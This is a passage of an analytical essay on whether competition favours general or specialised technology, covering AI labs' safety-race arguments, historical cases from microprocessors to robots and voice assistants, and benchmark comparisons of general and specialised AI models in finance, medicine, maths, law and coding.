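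The same table also describes a price-fixing cartel. Each member would gain by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does. A company's statement that it can't slow down alone therefore doesn't help distinguish the two cases. They differ in whether the extra units come from a safer public or from customers who get less for their money.

One critic, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let the established laboratories shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The details of Anthropic's earlier proposals make this less convincing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500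 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt until it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

Self-interest is easier to see in the measures against foreign rivals. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to block chip exports to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and act against distillation. These measures may well allow more time for safety work. They would also give Anthropic longer to earn money from each model before somebody copied it, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

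Amodei's account of competition is more hopeful than the table. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, attracts staff with it, and asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about it. He reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can make firms more cautious even while competition for customers makes them hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that recruits may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

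Companies' voluntary delays are better evidence of their freedom to slow down than the laws they ask for. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A leading company evidently has some freedom to slow down, but only by weeks. Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait four to six times as long.

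## Computers, robots and assistants before large language models

Firms were choosing between general and specialised machines decades before language models were sold, and several of those contests are over. The outcomes depended heavily on what the rivals competed on. The winning products could often do more kinds of work than the losing ones, but they rarely needed less supervision.

### The calculator order that produced a general chip

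In April 1969 Intel, a new company that planned to make memory chips, accepted an order from a Japanese firm that sold calculators under the name Busicom. The firm wanted seven kinds of chip, with separate ones for jobs such as arithmetic, timing and printing. Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed what Intel made instead, recalled in 1996 that Intel had too few designers for so many complicated parts. They also recalled that Marcian Hoff, whose job was only to liaise with the Japanese engineers, thought the firm's design needed too many connections between chips to meet the target price.

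Hoff proposed a small general-purpose computer that would build the calculator's complicated operations from simple instructions held in a memory chip, so it wouldn't need a special circuit for each one. Busicom's engineers worried that some functions would take too much memory. Stanley Mazor, who had just joined Intel, answered with a 20-byte program that let a one-byte code stand for a longer sequence of steps. In October Busicom's managers chose Intel's design because it was simpler and flexible enough to suit their plan to use the same chips in billing machines and cash registers.

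The processor, called the 4004, had about 2,300 transistors. Adding a square-root function to the calculator took only one more memory chip. But Busicom had exclusive rights to the 4004, and people at Intel generally thought it was good mostly for calculators. Federico Faggin, who led the detailed design, used one to control the machine that tested other 4004s, to show managers that it had other uses. Then Busicom got into financial trouble and needed cheaper chips to keep up with its rivals. Intel lowered the price in exchange for the right to sell the 4004 for anything except desktop calculators. The Computer History Museum, in *Intel's Microprocessor*, credits Intel with seeing the potential for other sales, but according to the designers, the company needed a lot of persuading.

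Competition over the price of calculators helped to release a general technology, the 4004 chip. Its designers expected it to control equipment, and that is mostly what its successors do. Microcontrollers are small processors that run devices such as microwave ovens. By 1995 manufacturers were making a few billion of them a year, while personal computers sold in the tens of millions. More than half of those microcontrollers were still about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips. A microwave oven contains a general processor, but its owner can use the oven only to heat food. This is a close precedent for putting a general model behind specialised products.

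### How word processors became programs

In the mid-1970s, an office that wanted to edit text on a screen usually bought a machine that did nothing else. One of the first, from a start-up called Vydec, cost $18,000. In 1976 Wang Laboratories released a range of word processors with menus that a secretary could learn quickly, and the larger models let up to 14 people share files. At Wang's peak, about 80% of the 2,000 largest corporations used its word processors, according to NDTV's *How not to stay on top*. Each workstation ran on an Intel 8080, a descendant of Intel's first microprocessors, so its hardware was already general-purpose, but Wang sold it only for word processing.

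Early personal computers were much worse at word processing than dedicated machines. The Apple II of 1977 showed only 40 characters on a line and had no lower-case letters. When a reviewer compared 14 dedicated systems and programs for small computers in late 1981, three of the best four were still dedicated systems. But the full-screen dedicated machines cost between $6,000 and $16,000, and a cheaper personal computer could also run a spreadsheet. The programs improved largely by copying the machines. MultiMate, for example, sold well because its screens looked like Wang's. By the mid-1980s many companies were switching to personal computers, and Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992.

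The personal computer replaced Wang's dedicated word processors before it could do everything they could. Offices that switched often gave up easy file sharing for years. The personal computer only had to be good enough for word processing, because its low price and other uses made up for the features it lacked.

Wang sold minicomputers as well as word processors, and from 1979 it tried to expand its word processors into complete office systems, later adding email and telephone functions. NDTV's explanation, which blames Wang for clinging to the idea that people mainly wanted word processing, is therefore too simple. The office systems were expensive, and some of their features arrived late or never. Wang had to provide the range of functions itself, whereas anyone could write a program for the IBM personal computer.

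Neither dedicated word processors nor desktop computers became much more autonomous. Companies had bought word processors for central typing departments, partly to save on secretaries. Once computers were cheap enough to put on every desk, managers began to type their own letters.

### Why general technologies often start in small markets

Timothy Bresnahan, who had helped develop the theory of general-purpose technologies, later asked how anyone comes to invent one. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) argues that this is difficult because the people who could build the technology often don't know what other industries would do with it, and those industries can't ask for it because they don't know what is possible.

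Bresnahan puts this in a simple model. Suppose an invention costs *r* to develop and earns *V* by itself. Together with somebody else's invention it would create extra value *W*, of which the first inventor would get a share *s*. The inventor goes ahead if

*V* − *r* + *s* × *k* × *W* > 0,

where *k* is the inventor's estimate of the chance of finding a partner invention that works with it. Say *V* is $6 million, *r* is $10 million, *W* is $20 million and *s* is a half. If *k* is 0.2, the inventor expects to lose $2 million and does nothing. Once the other invention is on sale and people can see what it does, *k* might rise to 0.8, and the same project is worth $4 million. The first product has to pay for itself in some smaller market before it can reveal the larger one.

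Scientists and engineers built electronic computers in the 1940s for calculations such as artillery tables, and the military paid for the work. IBM already sold machines for business records, but it was investing overwhelmingly in mechanical and electromechanical ones. IBM and many others saw that electronic computers could also handle accounts and stock control only after the scientific machines existed. Business use turned out to be a much larger market. IBM won that market because it knew its customers' needs, although it was rarely the technical leader.

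With personal computers, too, a less valuable use came first, an order Bresnahan calls an "inversion". The first buyers were hobbyists, and in 1978 Apple suggested using the Apple II for games, household budgets and switching lights on at random while the owner was away. The spreadsheet and the word processor, which made the machines valuable to offices, came from outside the companies that had founded the industry.

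The model also shows how specialised products can lead to a general one. Suppose a general component would cost $50 million to develop and earn $10 million from each of ten trades, but its inventor understands the needs of only three. The expected income is $30 million, so nobody builds it. If firms then sell specialised versions in four of the other trades, the inventor can learn what those trades need, and the expected income could rise to $70 million. Those four trades may pay less once they have their own products, and Bresnahan notes that strong patents on the specialised versions could block the general one.

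Bresnahan chose these cases partly because he expected to find this kind of ignorance in office computing. He also gives examples where it mattered less. Minicomputer makers were engineers selling to other engineers, so they knew what their customers wanted. IBM planned its mainframe business in advance once the basic technology was public.

A small first market leads to generality much more easily if outsiders can adapt the product. The first computers had a narrow market, but scientists had designed them as general calculating machines and shared the design openly, so accountants could then put them to new uses. In Moravec's plan for robots, a vacuum cleaner was supposed to create a market for later skills, but nobody can program an ordinary robot vacuum to fold a shirt.

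### Expert systems and the machines that ran them

Some early AI researchers wanted programs that could reason about anything. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957, could solve logic exercises and puzzles but had almost no knowledge of any trade, and it remained a research program. When companies bought AI in the 1980s, they mostly bought expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules to the facts of a case. A financial planner could enter a client's salary, savings and attitude to risk, and the system would suggest investments. XCON, one of the best known, worked out which parts were needed for each order of a Digital Equipment Corporation computer.

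*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of 1980s AI companies, reports that sales of expert systems reached $74 million in 1985. Several of the leading suppliers sold "shells", which could draw conclusions from rules but came without any rules of their own. A bank and a hospital could in principle use the same shell, but each had to interview its experts, write down what they knew and connect the system to its records, and few customers had staff who could do this. Phillips concludes that the way to make money was to sell finished solutions to particular problems.

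The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Palladian, which sold finished business applications, also struggled, perhaps because it took its knowledge from academics rather than people in the industry. Customers had few general reasoning products to choose from, so the expert systems did not beat capable general rivals. The shells do show that a general product can leave its buyer with most of the cost, since adapting a shell to a new task cost nearly as much as building a system from scratch.

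The whole industry also sold much less than people expected. Forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. Many of the systems that companies bought never went into regular use.

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language Lisp. AI researchers liked Lisp because its programs could easily handle lists of symbols and write other programs, but ordinary computers ran it inefficiently. A short program to multiply a series of numbers compiled into 576 bits of instructions on a PDP-10, a common research computer, but only 160 bits on an early Lisp machine. Lisp programs on the PDP-10 could also use only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for a large expert system.

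The market leader in Lisp machines was Symbolics, which researchers from MIT's AI laboratory founded in 1980. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that the company's income from products fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988. By then a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A general-purpose workstation from Sun started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for developers and could also do other work.

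Symbolics had other problems. Graylin and colleagues blame confused goals, weak marketing and machines that arrived up to two years late. The company had also relied on customers funded by the American missile-defence programme, and that funding was running out. But they add that Sun's cheaper machines eventually drove every maker of Lisp machines out of that market, so one company's management can't be the whole explanation.

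The same customers had therefore bought specialised software and then moved it onto general hardware. A bank could replace its expensive Lisp machine with a general-purpose computer once cheap processors were fast enough to run its loan-assessment program. The program itself stayed specialised because its knowledge was about loans.

### When specialised chips pay

Computing has since moved back towards specialised chips. Most modern AI computation runs on chips that do fewer things well than an ordinary processor. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) attribute both the long success of general processors and the return of specialised ones to how quickly general processors improve.

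A buyer with a fixed budget can get one specialised chip or a series of general ones, each better than the last. Let *P*ₛ be the speed of the specialised chip, *P*ᵤ the starting speed of the general one and *r* its yearly improvement. Let *T* be the number of years for which the price of the specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with up-to-date general ones. In a simple version of their comparison, the specialised chip does more work over that time if

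*P*ₛ × *T* > *P*ᵤ × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / ln(1 + *r*).

If *T* is five years and general chips improve by 48% a year, as they did at the peak of Moore's law, the specialised chip needs to start out 3.1 times as fast. If they improve by 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, it needs to start out only 1.2 times as fast.

The number of chips matters as well, because someone has to pay for the design. Making a specialised chip with the best available technology cost about $80 million in 2018. That adds $8,000 to each chip if the maker sells 10,000 of them, but only $80 if it sells a million. Thompson and Spanuth estimate how many it has to make before specialising pays:

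| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown makes specialised chips worthwhile for much smaller markets. As customers switch to them, the makers of general chips have less income to pay for improvements, which gives more customers a reason to switch. Users with small or unusual needs then have to rely on general chips that hardly improve.

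This also helps to explain what happened to Lisp machines, which had a small market at a time when general chips were improving fast. Both conditions hurt a specialised product. Graphics chips, by contrast, had a large market in video games long before AI researchers started using them. A typical graphics chip runs at about a third of an ordinary processor's speed but does about 100 times as many calculations at once. That suits neural networks, which repeat the same simple arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading maker, estimated that an image-recognition network ran at least 35 times as fast on a graphics chip as on an ordinary processor. By then Google had built a chip specifically for neural networks.

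A chip that mainly multiplies tables of numbers can run a model that translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, because all of those tasks use the same arithmetic. These chips are therefore not evidence that AI products will be specialised. General models have made specialised chips more worthwhile, because thousands of uses now need the same kind of calculation. The software became more general as the hardware became more specialised, the reverse of what happened to Lisp machines and expert systems.

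The argument can be applied to models, with some caution. If general models keep improving quickly, the next one may overtake a firm's specialised model before that model has earned back its cost. If general models improve more slowly, a specialised model's small lead could last for years. But a firm can also improve its specialised model by rebuilding it from each new general model.

### Robots with one job

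In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot arm to work in a New Jersey factory, lifting hot metal castings out of a machine. Its makers called it Unimate, from "universal automation". The arm could repeat any sequence of movements within its reach, but the finished installation was less universal, because engineers had to fit the arm with a suitable gripper, arrange the parts in front of it and program each movement. Preparing an arm for one task often costs more than the arm itself, so factories tend to keep it on that task for years.

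Robot makers have competed mainly on precision, speed, reliability and price. Their robot arms work whole shifts without anyone directing them, usually in surroundings arranged to prevent surprises. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and most of them did one kind of job.

Rethink Robotics tried to compete on flexibility. In 2012 it began selling Baxter, a two-armed robot that cost about $22,000 and learned a task when a worker moved its arms through the steps. Its springy joints made it safer to work beside but less accurate. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold single arms that were also fairly easy to program and much more precise, and factories preferred them. Rethink closed in 2018. Factory owners wanted a robot that was easy to move to another job, but not if it did the first job less well.

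Before founding Rethink, Rodney Brooks helped found iRobot, whose Roomba made the robot vacuum a mass-market product in 2002. iRobot tried to expand into other chores with separate machines for washing floors and cleaning gutters. The Chinese brands that now lead the vacuum market took many of its customers. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan to hand ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that made its vacuums.

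Debt and American tariffs contributed to iRobot's collapse, so it is not clean evidence about the effects of competition. But iRobot's customers had gone to other vacuum makers rather than to general robots. One of those makers, Roborock, eventually took the step that Moravec had expected. In 2025 it began selling a vacuum with a folding arm that could pick up socks and other light objects. It cost about $2,600, and reviewers found the arm unreliable.

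Humanoid robots are a more direct attempt at generality. Factories and homes are designed for the human body, so a robot of the same shape could in principle do many jobs without a special gripper or a rearranged room. Developers also train general models to control robots. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a model that could direct wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made frequent mistakes.

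The first paid work for humanoid robots was much narrower than their shape suggests. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Agility Robotics' Digit had by then moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes in a Georgia warehouse. A cheaper robot arm or conveyor could do similar jobs. In January 2026 Hyundai said its Atlas robots would start by putting car parts in order from 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030, once they had proved safe and useful at the simpler job.

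Home robots had less autonomy at first. The company 1X began taking orders for Neo, its $20,000 humanoid, in October 2025. It said that, if the owner agreed, an employee could remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. A person does much of the thinking then, so the range of chores the robot completes is a poor measure of its own generality.

Humanoids could still follow the personal computer's path. A factory might buy one to move boxes, and a later software update might let it do another job at little extra cost. The Roomba could not take on new jobs this way because it had no hands. For humanoids to succeed like this, their price has to fall far enough that the first job or two justifies buying one.

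### Assistants made of narrow functions

Apple and Amazon sold general assistants long before they had general models. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released the Echo speaker, with its assistant Alexa, in 2014. People could speak to both assistants in ordinary sentences, so the assistants seemed able to handle almost any request.

Alexa matched each spoken request to a purpose on a list. For "set a timer for ten minutes", it turned the sound into text, chose the most likely purpose, "set timer", filled in the detail, ten minutes, and ran a program written for that purpose. A developer who wanted to add pizza orders had to define each kind of request, give examples of how people might phrase it and write the code that placed the order. Siri worked in broadly the same way. When Apple let other companies' apps respond to Siri in 2016, it allowed only a few kinds of request,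 such as sending messages and booking rides.

Amazon competed by adding functions to Alexa. By 2019, outside developers had built more than 100,000 of these, called "skills", but Alexa still had little generality. Customers had to know a skill existed and often had to remember its name. Most kept using the speaker for music, timers, the weather and smart lights. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes Alexa, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

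Bostrom's argument about the cost of special software fits this case well. Popular requests were easy to cover, and each new skill after that was useful to fewer people. No list of skills could cover a request such as "move my dentist's appointment to a day when the children are at school", which combines several functions in a way nobody had programmed.

After ChatGPT showed customers what a more general assistant was like, Amazon and Apple began to rebuild their own. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. It uses language models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's, to work out what the customer wants. It then uses "experts", Amazon's term for groups of software and instructions for particular jobs such as controlling lights or booking a table. Apple promised a more capable Siri in 2024 but had to delay it. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of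 models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models.

The assistants kept their narrow functions when they were rebuilt around language models. A language model can understand a request to dim the lights, but it still needs a reliable connection to the lamp. The model replaced the part that handled unpredictable language, where the lists had failed. This is much like the arrangement Drexler described in 2023, in which a versatile service coordinates others. The assistants are also somewhat more autonomous, since the model can now choose several steps itself.

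### What the cases can show

Any list of famous products favours general technologies. Historians write about the microprocessor because it spread so widely, while few people remember the custom chips that worked and then went out of use. Some general products also failed, including the Xerox Star, a networked office computer with windows, icons and a mouse that went on sale in 1981 at $16,595 per workstation. It could do much more than a Wang word processor, but it was slow and expensive and sold poorly. Baxter and the Star suggest that customers pay for generality only when the product is also cheap enough and good enough at their main task.

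Whether general or specialised products won in each case also depends on what counts as the product. Personal computers, which are general machines, replaced dedicated word processors, but the word processing programs that ran on them were specialised. A personal computer could run both a spreadsheet and a game, but only after somebody had written the software for each. Tens of thousands of firms made a living from such specialised programs. A historian in 1990 could reasonably have concluded from the same evidence either that competition favours general machines or that it favours specialised software.

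The computer cases are therefore good evidence that competitors will share a general component when it is cheap and improving quickly, but poor evidence about whether one system will do most jobs, because no earlier general component came with the knowledge needed to do them. A language model already has some of that knowledge. A user can often describe a new task to it in a paragraph, whereas a personal computer needed a new program and an expert-system shell needed months of interviews with experts. This removes much of the work of adapting a general system to each task, which kept software specialised, provided the model can do the task as well as software built for it.

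## Do general models beat specialised ones at the specialist's task?

General language models have caught up with many systems built for a single field, mostly in work that consists of words, code or mathematical argument. Specialised systems still lead at playing chess and at predicting storms and protein shapes. In these comparisons, "specialised" can mean a model trained from scratch on one kind of data, a general model with extra training, or a general model with narrow instructions.

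### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those Bloomberg had published for its model. GPT-4 scored 76 to BloombergGPT's 43 at answering questions about company reports, and 86 to 51 at judging whether a sentence of financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly ahead, by 61 to 57, at picking out the names of people, companies and places.

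GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of specialising. FinBERT has less than a hundredth of BloombergGPT's parameters but scored 84 on the news test after training on labelled examples of that one task, so a bank that only wanted to sort headlines had little need for GPT-4.

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored about 82% with a simple prompt. That November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). For each question, their software found similar practice questions and showed GPT-4 worked answers to them. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options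 in a different order, and the software took the most common answer. The better prompt put GPT-4 ahead of Google's medically trained model, but it required several answers from a large model for every question.

By 2025 many specialised models were small models that developers had adapted from general ones. Fin-R1, a financial model with seven billion parameters from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, averaged 75 on five tests, against 78 for DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly 100 times its size. It beat DeepSeek-R1 on the two tests about company reports. However, Fin-R1 was trained on about 60,000 examples of reasoning that came largely from DeepSeek-R1, so its scores were partly the result of distillation from the general model.

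In medicine, Google's MedGemma scored 87.7% on MedQA in July 2025, within three points of DeepSeek-R1 at about a tenth of the running cost. A month later the Chinese company Baichuan released Baichuan-M2, a medical model that beat every other open-weight model on the hard part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. It scored about 35%, but OpenAI's new general model, GPT-5, scored 46%. In both fields, specialising made small models much more competitive but did not put them clearly ahead of the best general ones.

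### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems a year, worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted them with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

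At the 2025 maths Olympiad, Google used Gemini Deep Think, which The Express Tribune describes as a general-purpose model. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the official time. Google and OpenAI both scored 35 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The organisers had invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

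Google had prepared its general model specially for mathematics, with extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems. Developers could now win a gold medal with either a general or a specialised system.

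Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July 2026 that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Huawei entered its AI assistant, known as Celia or Xiaoyi, which 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes as an agent system built on the openPangu 2.0 Pro model. Xiaohongshu described its entry, dots-note-3.0, as a large language model. Both systems therefore seem to be built on general models, but developers can give a general model a lot of extra training on contest problems before it competes.

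In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which sell general models, and from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. Das said that all four got full marks. There was no official grading, but if the results are right, the contest has become too easy to separate general systems from specialised ones.

Specialised systems may still be cheaper to run. The Chinese system TongGeometry handles only geometry. Its developers claim that it takes less than half as long as its American competitors and needs simpler computing resources, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths* (2026). TongGeometry can also invent problems, three of which appeared in a Chinese qualifying exam and an American Olympiad in 2024.

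### Where specialists still lead

Language models learn mainly from text, whereas AlphaFold learned from the measured positions of atoms in proteins. Anthropic's Mythos-class models have beaten dedicated protein models at a task other than predicting a protein's full structure. A general agent that needs a structure can run AlphaFold.

AlphaFold itself has become broader. The 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) reports that the model was more accurate than many tools built for just one of those combinations. The same physical forces hold all these molecules together, so training on one kind can help with another. AlphaFold 3 is more general than the tools it beat, but it still works only on molecules.

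Google DeepMind's hurricane model is similarly broad. Forecasters used to rely on some models for a storm's path and others for its strength. DeepMind trained one model to predict both, using decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's path forecasts were more accurate, by up to 30% five days ahead, and its strength forecasts were about as accurate.

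The comparison is demanding because the official forecasters can consult DeepMind's model before they decide. However, it covers only part of one season, and it compares a specialised model with human experts and their other tools. A chatbot could run DeepMind's program and explain the forecast to a mayor, though nobody would expect it to compute the weather itself from millions of temperature and pressure readings.

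General language models have competed at chess. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for them in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Chess engines such as Stockfish have ratings of around 3,600. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. With a gap of 2,400, that is one point in a million games. Human and computer ratings come from different pools of players, so this is only a rough indication, and general models have improved a great deal since 2025. But Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on a laptop, so a general agent that wanted the best move would do well to run Stockfish.

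A more general method once overtook Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, had beaten Stockfish by 155 wins to six in 1,000 games, with the rest drawn. Stockfish's developers adopted part of the general method in 2020, when they added a small neural network, and regained the lead.

### Cursor's coding model

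Cursor's coding assistant can use models from several developers, including its own, Composer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) presents Composer 2 as a specialised model for software engineering. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from Moonshot AI. It trained the model further to predict text, using material with a lot of code, then used reinforcement learning in a close copy of the Cursor product. Models that got better at predicting code in the first stage also did better after the second.

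For the next version, Composer 2.5, the company used 25 times as many artificial tasks. For example, the model might have to delete a feature from an application and then pass a test that everything else still worked. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On the company's own test, CursorBench, it came first when every model used its default settings. It was also cheaper than GPT-5.5.

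The difference could mean that CursorBench is closer than the independent tests to what Cursor's customers do, or that Cursor trained the model in conditions unusually close to its own test. Both are probably true to some extent, and both make Composer a better choice inside Cursor than outside it. A programmer who uses other software has more reason to trust the independent tests.

### Harvey's legal models

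Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, abandoned its first specialised model. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that four general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, overtook that model on Harvey's own test of legal work. Harvey then concentrated on connecting other companies' models to legal documents and tools. In 2026 it started training models again, this time from open-weight models already good at general tasks.

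Harvey also released a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, with 1,250 tasks. Each task gives the model a client's documents and a short instruction like one a law firm partner might give. Lawyers wrote more than 75,000 criteria for grading the results, or about 60 per task. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, since a report that misses two of ten risks isn't safe to use. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that in the first results, from May 2026, every frontier model passed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

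Fireworks AI, which sells training and computing for open-weight models, then worked with Harvey on a sample of 100 tasks. It fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on examples of the model's own successful legal work:

| System | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Average share of criteria met | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
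| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |

The fine-tuned model passed one more of the 100 tasks than Opus for less than a tenth of the cost, but Opus met more of the individual criteria. A one-task difference is far too small to rank the models. If the tasks are a random sample, the margin of error on the gap is about ten points either way, and another 100 tasks could easily put Opus ahead. Running both models on all 1,250 tasks would still leave a margin of about three points.

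The improvement from 11 to 15 is uncertain too. In the best case, the fine-tuned model passed the same 11 tasks as before and four new ones. If fine-tuning had made no difference and four results had changed by chance, all four would have been improvements one time in 16.

The cost saving is much clearer, but nearly all of it came from choosing an open-weight general model that was already close to Opus, not from specialisation. Kimi cost $75 before fine-tuning and $84 afterwards.

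Fireworks also tested another open-weight model, GLM 5.1, with the option to call Opus for advice when uncertain. GLM did so slightly less than once per task on average. The pair passed 18 tasks for $368, whereas GLM alone passed 12 for $121. The sample is again small, but both models in the best-scoring system were general.

Further training had larger effects later in the year. *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) reports that Harvey and the company Applied Compute raised the share of criteria GLM 5.1 met from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Harvey trained its next model, Tenet, from Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that training almost doubled the share of tasks the model passed, an increase of nine percentage points, and put Tenet second on the benchmark. Tenet came first on a separate test of contract work, but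 that test has only 50 tasks, so Tenet's two-point improvement over Kimi K3 amounts to one extra task.

Tenet also improved on tests from other companies that it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned more than what Harvey's graders reward. But the software around the model, called a harness, accounts for some of its lead. On a legal test from the company Mercor, Kimi K3 with no further training rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when run in Harvey's harness. Harvey used that harness for Tenet and compared the result mainly with other models' published scores. *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, a Stanford student project by Nguyen and Reilly, found that a legal harness helped a small model on Harvey's benchmark where further training did not. A specialised product can therefore beat a general one even when its model is no better at law.

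### One general agent or a team of specialists?

Developers can also specialise the agents in a system while using one general model for all of them. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small market of such agents, which differed only in their instructions and tools.

At each step, the agents whose instructions apply to the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act gets a reward if the answer is right. Suppose one agent bids 2 to find a company's accounts, a second bids 5 to write the answer, and a correct answer earns 10. The first agent makes a profit of 3 and the second a profit of 5. Agents also pay rent. The software removes those that run out of money and makes altered copies of the richest ones, so the surviving agents are those whose work helps produce a right answer.

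In the financial experiment, each specialist had one of four tools, such as searching official company filings or searching the web. After 30 training tasks, the market answered 12 of 20 test questions correctly, while a single agent with all four tools answered nine. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with every tool to the market. Its numbers rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one, while the two search specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

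Qi and colleagues think the generalist lost because its instructions became too broad. After each failure, it got another general warning, such as to check every source or cover every year. The agent that searched filings got precise rules against its common mistakes, such as using figures from the wrong financial year.

The market of agents did not consistently beat a single agent. In mathematics, a market using the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9%, well below the 51.9% the same model scored alone, though the market's best run reached 57.0%. In finance, the market averaged 52.5%, above the single agent's 45%.

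Another experiment in the paper compares general models with a specialised program. The task was to arrange calculations on an AI chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. DOSA, a program written for this kind of problem, averaged 80.2, where lower is better. A single agent using the general model Gemma 4 reached 43.1, and the market of agents reached 39.3. Dividing up the work helped a little, but most of the improvement over DOSA came with a single general agent.

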